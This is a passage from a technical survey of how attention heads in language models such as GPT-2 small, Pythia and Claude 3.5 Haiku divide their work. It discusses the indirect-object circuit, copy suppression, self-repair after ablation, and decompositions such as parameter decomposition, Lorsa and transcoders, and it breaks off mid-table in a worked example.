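In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which one of two names appears twice. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. On prompts built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score, or logit, was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. Wang and colleagues used this logit difference to measure what each head contributes.

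The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads attend from the second "John" to the first "John" or the word after it, and their output encodes that the name is repeated and where it first occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name mover heads then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to.

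To find the heads that affect the prediction directly, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. They kept the other heads' outputs fixed, so the change could reach the prediction without passing through another head. Replacing head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name movers. The other two are the negative name movers, which work against the right answer.

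Wang and colleagues confirmed the division by testing the heads' OV matrices. For 1,000 prompts, they applied each head's OV matrix to the residual stream at a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was among them in over 95% of cases for the name movers and under 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the name was in the top five in 98% of cases for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head.

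| Layer | Name movers | Negative name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.6, 9.9 | none | 9.0, 9.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |
| 11 | none | 11.10 | 11.2, 11.9 |

Layer 10 is the only layer that contains both a name mover and a negative name mover, so it is the only one where a summed OV matrix mixes the two. The backup heads matter once the name movers are removed. The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues say that the negative heads share the name movers' properties except for the sign of what they write, but they give no figure for how similar the attention patterns of 10.0 and 10.7 are. An analyst would have to measure that similarity before treating the two heads as a pattern group.

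*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5. The head attended about equally to both names and copied both, without picking out the right one. This illustrates why the work of finding the right name and copying it is divided among heads.

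### What makes head 10.7 attend

If heads 10.0 and 10.7 always had the same attention pattern, we could add their OV matrices without losing any information about the layer's output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 attends under its own conditions. On ordinary web text, they found, it mainly lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already predict and that also occurs earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

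The weights support both halves of this description. McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector, the direction that represents a prediction of that token, as the head's query. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the key with the highest attention score was the same token. The match was weaker when the query was the token's embedding, which suggests that the head responds to what the model predicts rather than matching similar words. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose output scores the head's OV circuit lowered most.

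McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's output except its suppression of tokens that earlier layers predicted. This changed the model's predictions only 23.1% as much as replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9% of what the head does. The test is fairly lenient, because it keeps the head's real attention weights for the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly. It shows that most of the head's direct effect is suppression, but it doesn't show how to predict when the head will suppress a token or how strongly, which they say they cannot explain precisely.

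Head 10.0 depends on the S-inhibition heads, while 10.7 depends on what earlier layers have predicted. Neither head can use the other's output, because they are in the same layer. On the indirect-object prompts, the name movers in layer 9 have already promoted "Mary" by the time layer 10 runs, so both heads attend to that name.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer consists of only heads 10.0 and 10.7, and that full attention to a name adds 3 to the name's score through head 10.0 and subtracts 2 through head 10.7. These separate effects can't be recovered from the sum alone.

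| Heads that attend to the name, each with weight 0.6 | Actual effect on its score | Summed view with the average pattern |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| only 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| only 10.7 | −1.2 | 0.3 |

The summed view correctly gives the net effect when the heads attend alike. But it describes the pair as one weak name mover, so it gets the sign of the effect wrong whenever head 10.7 attends alone.

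This pair resembles the opposed heads of the regression model, but here the negative head does counteract the promotion of a name, and of many other words. In both cases the OV matrices have opposite signs, so an analyst can't tell from the signs alone whether one head suppresses what the other promotes.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues next removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the outputs of other heads changed. Eight backup name movers, which had contributed little before, now promoted the right name. The negative heads suppressed it less, and the effect of one of them, head 10.7, became positive.

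Copy suppression explains part of this compensation. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to these two heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so they attend more to it when the name movers are gone. How they detect the copying is unclear, because removing the name's unembedding direction from their queries hardly changed the behavior of most of them.

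Compensation makes it hard to say how much a head contributes. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and, when someone removes it, later heads add 1.9 more than before. The head's direct contribution is 2, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.1. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures what the head writes towards the prediction and the second measures how much the model depends on it. An analyst who used ablation alone would have ranked the three name movers near the bottom.

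Only later components respond to a removal, so the per-head sum for the layer itself is still exact. But adding the heads together doesn't avoid compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed whole attention layers one at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Wang and colleagues had suspected it as the cause.

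Compensation also occurs outside narrow tasks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested for it on a million tokens of varied text. In Pythia-1B, an open language model, many later-layer heads had a smaller effect when removed than their direct contribution would suggest, though the model rarely compensated fully. Some of these heads were in the last layer, with no other head or feed-forward layer after them. The only nonlinear step left is the final normalization, so part of the apparent compensation may be rescaling.

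Compensation also means that the indirect-object circuit's good performance doesn't show that its list of heads is complete. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, the gap between the two reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

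### Links between heads, read from their weights

Since the studies of GPT-2 small in 2022 and 2023, researchers have asked whether connections between heads can be found without choosing a task first. Elhage and colleagues had already scored the connection between heads in different layers by multiplying the two heads' matrices and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the factors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) argues that a few strong directions can dominate this score, and that it changes when the weights are rescaled in ways that should not matter.

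Their alternative compares only directions. In GPT-2 small, a head can write into a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and a later head computes its query from another 64-dimensional subspace. The projection kernel measures their overlap as

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The result is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces in 768 dimensions score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average.

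The largest overlaps include several known links from the indirect-object circuit. The output of S-inhibition head 8.10 overlaps strongly with the query subspaces of name mover 9.6 and backup heads 10.1 and 10.6. The output of 10.7 overlaps with the query subspace of 11.10, as expected if the second negative head responds to what the first has suppressed. With the older score, more of the top links were between heads outside any known class. The overlaps between outputs and value subspaces were mostly hard to interpret.

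These results support treating heads separately, since the same measurement on a summed matrix would be useless. If the sum of a layer's OV matrices has full rank, its output subspace is the whole residual stream, which contains every later head's query subspace, so every later head would get the maximum score of 64. The kernel can link two heads, but it doesn't show whether one promotes or suppresses what the other reads, because reversing the sign of a head's output weights leaves its output subspace unchanged.

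### Explaining a pattern through features

A head's weights alone aren't enough to explain why it attends to a particular word in a particular text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild the residual stream from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognizable, such as names of aunts and uncles.

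An attention score is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector. If the vectors at two positions are sums of features $v_a$ and $u_b$ with strengths $f_a$ and $g_b$, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

$$\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\; v_a\,G^h\,u_b^\top$$

where $G^h$ is again the scaled QK matrix. (In practice, a constant term and the autoencoder's error come on top.) Kamath and colleagues call this list of terms a QK attribution. It explains a head's score for one pair of positions but not the competition between positions in the softmax.

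They also split each link between a source feature $v_s$ and a target feature $v_t$ by head. Head $h$ contributes $f_s f_t\, a_{ts}^h\, v_s W^h v_t^\top$, where $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the features' strengths and $a_{ts}^h$ is the head's attention weight from the target position to the source. Anthropic's earlier maps of the model's computation took the attention patterns as given and added these terms over all heads. For "Aunt Sally", such a map shows little more than "Sally" at one position causing "Sally" at another, which is arithmetically correct but doesn't explain why the model copied that word.

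Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, "No". Similar features at "banana" feed into both answers, but through different heads. Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit and write a signal that the statement is plausible. Discordance heads attend when the two don't fit and write a signal that it is implausible. A sum of these heads' OV matrices would link "banana" to both conclusions without showing which one applies. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, attention shifted from the concordance to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No".

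Kamath and colleagues also found compensation. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads.

### Are the clear heads typical?

Researchers selected all of these examples by choosing tasks with clear answers, looking for heads with large effects, and publishing the ones they could explain. The indirect-object circuit covers less than a fifth of GPT-2 small's heads, and researchers studied it on sentences from a few templates. It is also so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that lists the main groups of heads but wrongly claims that S-inhibition heads lower the subject's score directly.

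Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this worry in *HeadVis*. They used an Anthropic tool, also called HeadVis, that displays what a head does across a broad range of text, and concluded that this behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, known for tracking the width of lines, also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and between the parts of long words. A head known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions seems to copy, more generally, whatever the model has marked as relevant. They could explain a third head only in part. In test sentences listing a country's cities and one foreign city, its attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the country's own in 98% of cases, but the pattern was much less clear in ordinary text.

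The worry is justified for any claim that a typical head has one job that a person can name. It is a weaker objection to the per-head view as an account of what a layer computes. A single pair of heads such as 10.0 and 10.7 is enough to show that adding OV matrices can hide separate mechanisms, even if the other heads are hard to interpret. A head with three unrelated jobs still has only one attention pattern on a given text and one OV matrix, and the layer's output is still the sum over these pattern-matrix pairs. Some results also did not depend on a narrow task. McDougall and colleagues tested 10.7 on general web text, and it also had the strongest suppressing effect of any head in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens.

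HeadVis also shows that analyzing a head's attention pattern separately from its OV matrix can make an unfamiliar head easier to explain. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head was unusual only in where it attended. Its QK matrix matched the sounds of the two line endings, and its OV matrix copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head's would.

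Luger and colleagues do not regard heads as the final units. They would like to split the line-width head into three heads with one job each and check that together these reproduce the original. They also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but as of May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behavior becomes clear only when the heads are viewed together.

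## Decompositions of language models that cut across heads

To capture behaviors spread over several heads, researchers have trained decompositions that can ignore the boundaries between heads. One method splits the layer's weights, some train a replacement for the layer, and others decompose only its output. Most of these methods find units that draw on several heads. This doesn't by itself justify adding those heads' OV matrices, because each head still has its own attention pattern.

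### Splitting weights into parts that survive ablation

Adversarial parameter decomposition starts from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 128. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, or parts:

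$$W = \sum_c v_c\,u_c + \Delta$$

Here $v_c$ is a column of numbers and $u_c$ is a row. Multiplying a token's vector $x$ by one part gives $(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c$, which is $u_c$ scaled by how much of the direction $v_c$ the token's vector contains. The matrix $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts, so adding it makes the decomposition exact. There can be more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns.

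Many sums satisfy this equation, so training has to select among them. A second network predicts, for every token, how necessary each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these predictions towards 0, but it also penalizes any change in the model's output that results from weakening or removing parts with low scores. Multiplying a part with a score of 0 by any number between 0 and 1 must leave the output unchanged. Training draws some of the multipliers at random, and an adversary selects others by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

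The adversary matters because parts can cancel each other. Suppose one part writes 5 along some direction and another writes −5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tested only joint removal could count both as unnecessary. The adversary would remove just one, leaving the other's contribution uncancelled, so both parts count as necessary.

After training, about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. With all the parts switched on and $\Delta$ left out, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the necessary parts, those with scores above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

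### Previous-token attention in several heads

One matrix holds the query weights of all the heads side by side, so the row $u_c$ of a query part consists of six blocks of 128 numbers, one per head, where $u_c^h$ is the block for head $h$. The same applies to key parts. In layer 1 (the second layer), the model uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, and most of them have nonzero weights in every head.

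Because queries and keys are both sums of parts, each attention score is a sum over pairs of parts. Apart from the usual scaling, the score that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\sum_c \sum_{c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\;\big(u_c^h\,R_{i-j}\,u_{c'}^{h\top}\big)\;(x_j \cdot v_{c'})$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that encodes distance. The first and last factors are the same for all heads. Only the middle factor differs between heads, and it depends on the distance but not on the tokens.

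Head 1 of this layer is a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before, and several other heads also attend there substantially. The two largest parts, query part 316 and key part 329, are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Their middle factor is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and in other heads. Since both parts are almost always active, the pair works much like a bonus that each head adds to the scores of recent tokens, whatever those tokens are.

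Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by ablating query parts one at a time. Only removing part 316 had a large effect, sharply reducing attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Subtracting just the pair's contribution from the attention scores on example prompts had the same result.

They then asked whether the heads also copy the same information from those recent tokens. To compare what two heads read, one can form the matrix $M^h = W^h W^{h\top}$ for each and compute

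$$S(M^a, M^b) = \frac{\text{tr}(M^a M^b)}{\|M^a\|\,\|M^b\|}$$

where $\|M\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Using $W^{h\top} W^h$ instead compares what the heads write. If each head read only one direction, $S$ would be the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions: 1 for the same direction, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 at right angles. With more directions, those that the OV matrix amplifies most count most. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues, by contrast, counts all directions in a subspace equally.

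Unrelated heads overlap too, so the measure needs a baseline. For random weights, the expected overlap is approximately the squared trace of $M$ divided by $d\,\|M\|^2$. The trace is about $d\,d_h$, and $\|M\|^2$ is about $d\,d_h(d + d_h + 1)$, which gives

$$\frac{d_h}{d + d_h + 1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.143$$

A simulation with 1,000 random pairs produced the same figure. For the actual comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the residual stream varies along it, because overlap in directions along which the data hardly vary has little effect. The value of 0.143 doesn't apply to this weighted version, because data concentrated in a few directions can make even unrelated heads look similar. They therefore had to simulate its baseline separately.

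The overlaps in what the heads read were close to this baseline or slightly below it, and the overlaps in what they write were close to it or slightly above it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these differences as very weak. The heads that attend to recent tokens read about as differently as unrelated heads would. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one reason may be capacity, since a single head can carry at most 128 dimensions of the previous token, while the five heads that seem to take part could together carry up to 640.

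Like the projection kernel, the overlap measure ignores signs, so the two opposed heads with OV matrices $I$ and $-I$ would score the maximum of 1 for both reading and writing. The cosine similarity between their OV matrices would be −1. Bushnaq and colleagues also computed this cosine similarity, and found that most pairs of heads in layer 1 looked like random pairs, although heads 1 and 2 were somewhat more alike.

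### A shared score component and separate softmaxes

One might now want to treat the previous-token heads as a pattern group and add up their OV matrices. The softmax stands in the way. Suppose that, at one position, head $h$'s score for token $j$ is $s_j + r_j^h$, where $s_j$ is common to all heads and $r_j^h$ is everything else. The attention weight is

$$a_j^h = \frac{e^{s_j}\,e^{r_j^h}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}\,e^{r_k^h}}$$

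The common component multiplies the ratio of token $j$'s weight to token $k$'s by the same factor, $e^{s_j - s_k}$, in every head. The weights still depend on the rest of each head's scores.

For example, suppose the common component adds 2 to the score of the nearest token. Head 1 adds nothing else, while head 2 also adds 3 to the score of a comma.

| | Nearest token | Comma | Oldest token |
|---|---|---|---|
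| Head 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Head 1 without the common component | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Head 2 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Head 2 without the common component | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Removing the common component reduces attention to the nearest token in both heads, as ablating part 316 did. But head 1 attends mostly to the nearest token and head 2 mostly to the comma. If their OV matrices are again $I$ and $-I$, which sum to zero, the layer still writes 0.53 times the nearest token minus 0.60 times the comma plus 0.07 times the oldest token.

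In the trained model, even the contribution of a shared pair differs between heads, because each head has its own blocks of weights. The plots in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* understate this because they rescale each head's interaction strengths to the same average and spread, on the grounds that a separate softmax makes such differences irrelevant. That is true of the average, since adding a constant to all of a row's scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the spread does affect them. For example, doubling the scores 2 and 1 changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. Two heads with identical curves in these plots can therefore have different attention patterns.

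In a second behavior in the same layer, query part 316 also interacts with key part 119. Key part 119 is necessary on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with common words such as "the". Through this pair, most heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, but at different ranges. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 to those a few tokens back, and head 2 only weakly to very recent ones. The heads' OV matrices again read from mostly different subspaces, but the subspaces they write to are somewhat more similar than those of random matrices.

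Some parts are spread across fewer heads. Query part 308, for example, responds to verbs such as "is" when they follow "it" or "there", and acts mainly in head 3 and less strongly in head 5.

Value parts need the heads' patterns as well. A value part reads one direction $v_c$ and has a block $u_c^h$ for each head, so it contributes

$$\sum_h A^h X\, v_c\, u_c^h\, W_O^h$$

to the layer's output. This is one part moved by six attention patterns. An analyst can drop the index on $A^h$ only if the patterns agree wherever $u_c^h W_O^h$ is not negligible. The decomposition cuts the weights across heads, but it leaves the softmaxes where they were.

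### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer, softmaxes included. Zhengfu He, Junxuan Wang and colleagues (a different team from the He and colleagues of the regression study) presented it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. A Lorsa layer contains thousands of units, each a small attention head whose value is a single number. Unit $u$ at position $i$ computes

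$$z_i^u = \sum_j a_{ij}^u\,(x_j \cdot w_V^u)$$

and writes $z_i^u$ times a fixed vector $w_O^u$. At each position only the units with the largest $z$ contribute, and the layer sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between this output and that of the original layer.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token | Distinct QK matrices |
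|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

To save parameters, Zhengfu He and colleagues let groups of units share a full-size QK matrix, with 64 units per matrix in Pythia-160M. Ideally each unit would have its own simple QK matrix, but accuracy fell sharply when they gave the units fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads have. Under the rule that keeps only the largest $z$, the set of active units changes from token to token, so no fixed sum of OV matrices describes a group. Without that rule, a group would be an ordinary head, and its units' OV matrices could be added up exactly.

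The new attention patterns helped only a little. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when Zhengfu He and colleagues trained its QK weights freely, and 12.4% when they froze those weights at the original heads' values.

Many units have narrow functions that are easy to interpret. One performs induction only for the word "you". For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B respond to the first number: one to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three. In an automated test, a language model explained the units of Pythia-160M about as well as it explained the features of sparse autoencoders.

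To trace a unit back to the original heads, Zhengfu He and colleagues write each head's output as a combination of the units' outputs. The coefficient for a unit is the head's share in it. Because the heads and the units add up to nearly the same vector, the shares in each unit add up to roughly 1. The units' output directions aren't perpendicular, so the method uses an oblique projection, which finds all the coefficients together. The vector (2, 1), for example, is 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so both coefficients are 1. Projecting it perpendicularly onto each direction separately would give coefficients of 2 and 1.5, which count part of the vector twice.

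The shares are averages over more than a million tokens. A unit counts as spread over $n$ heads if $n$ is the smallest number of heads whose shares together exceed 90%. According to the paper's main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but in its appendix the figure for Pythia-160M is about half, with a quarter of units coming mainly from two heads, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25% would match the share of units spread over three or more heads, though the paper doesn't define it that way. These counts also depend on the 90% threshold, since a unit with 85% from one head and 10% from another counts as spread over two.

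Units spread across heads are also weaker evidence of attention superposition than they may seem. The "you" unit draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, which are both induction heads. If two heads attend to the same tokens and write similar outputs, one unit can replace both, and its spread reflects redundancy. Superposition also requires each head to serve several functions. Units that combine heads with different attention patterns are the most relevant to the summed view, but the number of heads per unit doesn't distinguish them from units that combine near-duplicate heads.

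### Decomposing the output after the heads are added

Sparse autoencoders offer a simpler approach, which leaves the layer in place and looks for features in its output. Suppose an autoencoder detects a feature by measuring the output along a direction $e$. Before the autoencoder applies its threshold, the feature's strength at position $i$ is, up to a constant,

$$y_i\,e = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\,x_j W^h e$$

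The strength therefore splits exactly into contributions from each head and each earlier token. Summing these contributions over heads gives a quantity very close to effective subspace attention, except that the direction $e$ is learned in training, whereas the analyst knew it in advance in the factored toy processes.

Two 2024 studies cited by Zhengfu He and colleagues found features to which several heads contributed. One would expect some such features almost regardless of how the heads divide the computation, because the autoencoder receives only the sum of their outputs and isn't constrained to keep the heads separate. Jermyn and colleagues trained attention-output autoencoders at Anthropic and obtained broadly interpretable features, including some for induction. They also note that the heads behind a feature can change from prompt to prompt, and that the features don't explain why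 the heads attend where they do.

Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multitoken transcoders, which model how information moves. Each feature has an encoder that detects it at an earlier token, a decoder that writes it at a later one, and a fixed set of weights $\alpha_h$ that combine the layer's existing patterns into one:

$$\sum_h \alpha_h A^h$$

One study trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. At the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

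A transcoder with more freedom should do at least as well as a restricted one, so the direction of the result was predictable, but its size and the loss of interpretability were not. Jermyn and colleagues call the finding a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and label all of these results preliminary. Some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. This requires two heads with opposed OV matrices, as do the Mess3 factors whose effect alternates in sign.

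It may also be better to group features by their combined patterns. Many induction features had nearly the same weights $\alpha_h$. A cluster of such features behaves much like one head with a shared pattern and an OV matrix of higher rank, although possibly no actual head has that pattern. Jermyn and colleagues looked for distinct types of cluster, such as small ones for simple word associations and large ones for copying, but found a continuous range of sizes.

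### Singular vectors within a head

Units smaller than a head need not cross its boundaries. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply singular value decomposition to each head. This standard technique writes an OV matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices that read perpendicular directions $p_k$ and write perpendicular directions $q_k$, so that

$$A^h X W^h = \sum_k \sigma_k\, A^h X\, p_k\, q_k^\top$$

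with strengths $\sigma_k$. All the terms have the same attention pattern, so this split is exact and only refines the per-head view. (The full method adds the biases to the matrix and treats the QK matrix and the feed-forward layers similarly.)

To find out which directions matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues train a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each one. Training keeps the model's predictions close to the original and pushes the multipliers towards 0. As a multiplier falls, activations from an altered prompt replace the real ones. On the indirect-object task, a small share of the directions was enough to reproduce the model's behavior closely, and the name mover heads contained several overlapping subfunctions along different directions. Ahmad and colleagues found some directions hard to interpret.

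Singular vectors are perpendicular, but the feature directions a head reads need not be. If a head copies two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, no singular value decomposition can give each feature its own reading direction. The vectors also aren't unique when two singular values are equal. This makes the technique especially unreliable on a summed OV matrix. In the earlier example with two heads that each map one basis vector to the other, the sum has two equal singular values, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are valid singular directions. Each direction mixes the two heads, which may attend to different tokens.

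### A penalty that favors simpler heads

Before turning to transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues had tried to re-split attention into heads that are simple in both where they attend and what they write. Their attention replacement layer has many heads and learns to imitate an original layer, while a penalty keeps its weights simple. The most promising penalty for one head was

$$\big[\,\|\text{QK}\|_*\;\|\text{OV}\|_*\,\big]^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

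where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is small for matrices that are weak or have few strong directions.

A calculation shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose a layer implements four unrelated word associations, such as "keep" and "in" to "mind", and each needs one QK direction and one OV direction of strength 1. If one head implements all four, its QK and OV norms are both 4, and with $\beta = 0.75$ the penalty is $16^{0.75} = 8$. If four heads implement one each, the penalty is 1 per head, or 4 in total. Splitting the associations across heads gives a lower penalty whenever $\beta$ is above one half.

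Now suppose the layer performs induction, with four QK directions for matching and four OV directions for copying, where any match should trigger the full copying operation. One head again costs 8. If four heads each took over one matching direction, each would still need all four copying directions, and the total would be $4 \times 4^{0.75}$, or about 11.3. Keeping the head whole is cheaper whenever $\beta$ is below 1. (The comparison leaves aside that four separate softmaxes would not reproduce a single one exactly.)

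The penalty would also make the division among heads with equal attention patterns less arbitrary. Splitting one head into two identical halves multiplies the penalty by $2 \times 0.5^{0.75}$, or 1.19, whereas the same split can leave an ordinary weight decay penalty unchanged.

Some replacement heads implemented specific word associations and others appeared to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to train large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear measure for comparing their many design choices. They set the approach aside and turned to smaller experiments. They thought it could probably be made to work, though not easily, and said they might return to it.

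### How much comes from the training objective?

Training with a penalty that favors certain heads tends to pick out those heads. Similarly, the units of any learned decomposition may reflect what the training rewarded as much as how the model works. In parameter decomposition, the claim that parts span several heads deserves particular scrutiny.

Suppose heads 1 and 2 each have a mechanism that reads the same direction $v$. As separate parts, these would be $v\,u_1$ and $v\,u_2$, where $u_1$ has nonzero entries only in head 1's block and $u_2$ only in head 2's. Their sum, $v\,(u_1 + u_2)$, is also a rank-one matrix. If both mechanisms are necessary on the same tokens, the training objective penalizes two parts when they are separate and only one when they are merged, so it favors merging them. A part that spans heads may therefore mean only that several heads read the same signal on the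 same tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a part having weights in several heads is only weak evidence of a shared computation, and they rely more on ablating part 316. But ablating a part that combined separate mechanisms would also affect all of its heads at once. The experiment supports the claim that several heads use a common query signal to attend to recent tokens. It doesn't show whether this is one mechanism or several that read the same input, and the answer may depend partly on how we describe them.

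Bushnaq and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that their method requires fewer assumptions than its rivals. Transcoders replace part of a network with a different architecture, which can learn computations that the original never performed. Parameter decomposition only re-expresses the weights, so every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

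Robustness to ablation also rules out a decomposition that is only a lookup table, with a separate part for each training example that is marked as necessary only for that example. Without this requirement, such a decomposition could reproduce the model perfectly without revealing anything about it. It fails once the adversary can switch the supposedly unnecessary parts back on, because they interfere with each other. Consistent with this, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available by a factor of eight. In the transcoders they tested, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

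A case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that the explanation depends strongly on the search objective. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When they searched, without an adversary, for the fewest parts that still predicted "her", they found a six-part circuit that raised the probability to 0.895. An adversary could push it below 0.0005 by choosing which of the other parts to ablate. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six parts are enough to produce the answer but leave out most of the computation behind it.

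The full decomposition is robust only to limited adversarial search. Its predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues propose asking for robustness to the ablations that researchers would realistically perform, rather than complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that no useful explanation would include. They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

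Repeating the decomposition with a different random seed gave only partly similar results. The average cosine similarity between best-matching vectors was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole parts it was 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors. Transcoders that reproduce each layer's output separately had an average similarity of 0.81 between seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues respond that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between seeds. If so, part 316 may be specific to one run. The finding about recent tokens would be stronger if a similar part appeared in other runs.

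The other methods have different objectives, and most of them also find units that draw on several heads. This is some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one particular objective. But the methods all favor explanations with few active units, which rewards merging heads that do similar things. A direct check would be to decompose a model whose heads are known to work separately and count the units that are spread over several heads.

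## Interventions that give all heads the same attention pattern

Decompositions re-describe a layer that runs as usual. An experimenter can also change the layer, for example by overwriting every head's attention pattern with a single pattern $B$. In this shared-pattern counterfactual, the layer's output is

$$\sum_h B X W^h = B X \sum_h W^h = B X W_{\text{sum}}$$

This holds exactly for any weights, any input and any $B$. The summed OV matrix therefore correctly describes an altered layer in which all heads have the same attention pattern. For the opposed regression heads, the altered layer would always predict zero, although the real layer predicts well.

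### Three heads and two tokens

Suppose two tokens hold the single numbers 2 and −1, so that each head's OV matrix is also a single number.

| Head | OV weight | Attention to the first token | Average of the tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
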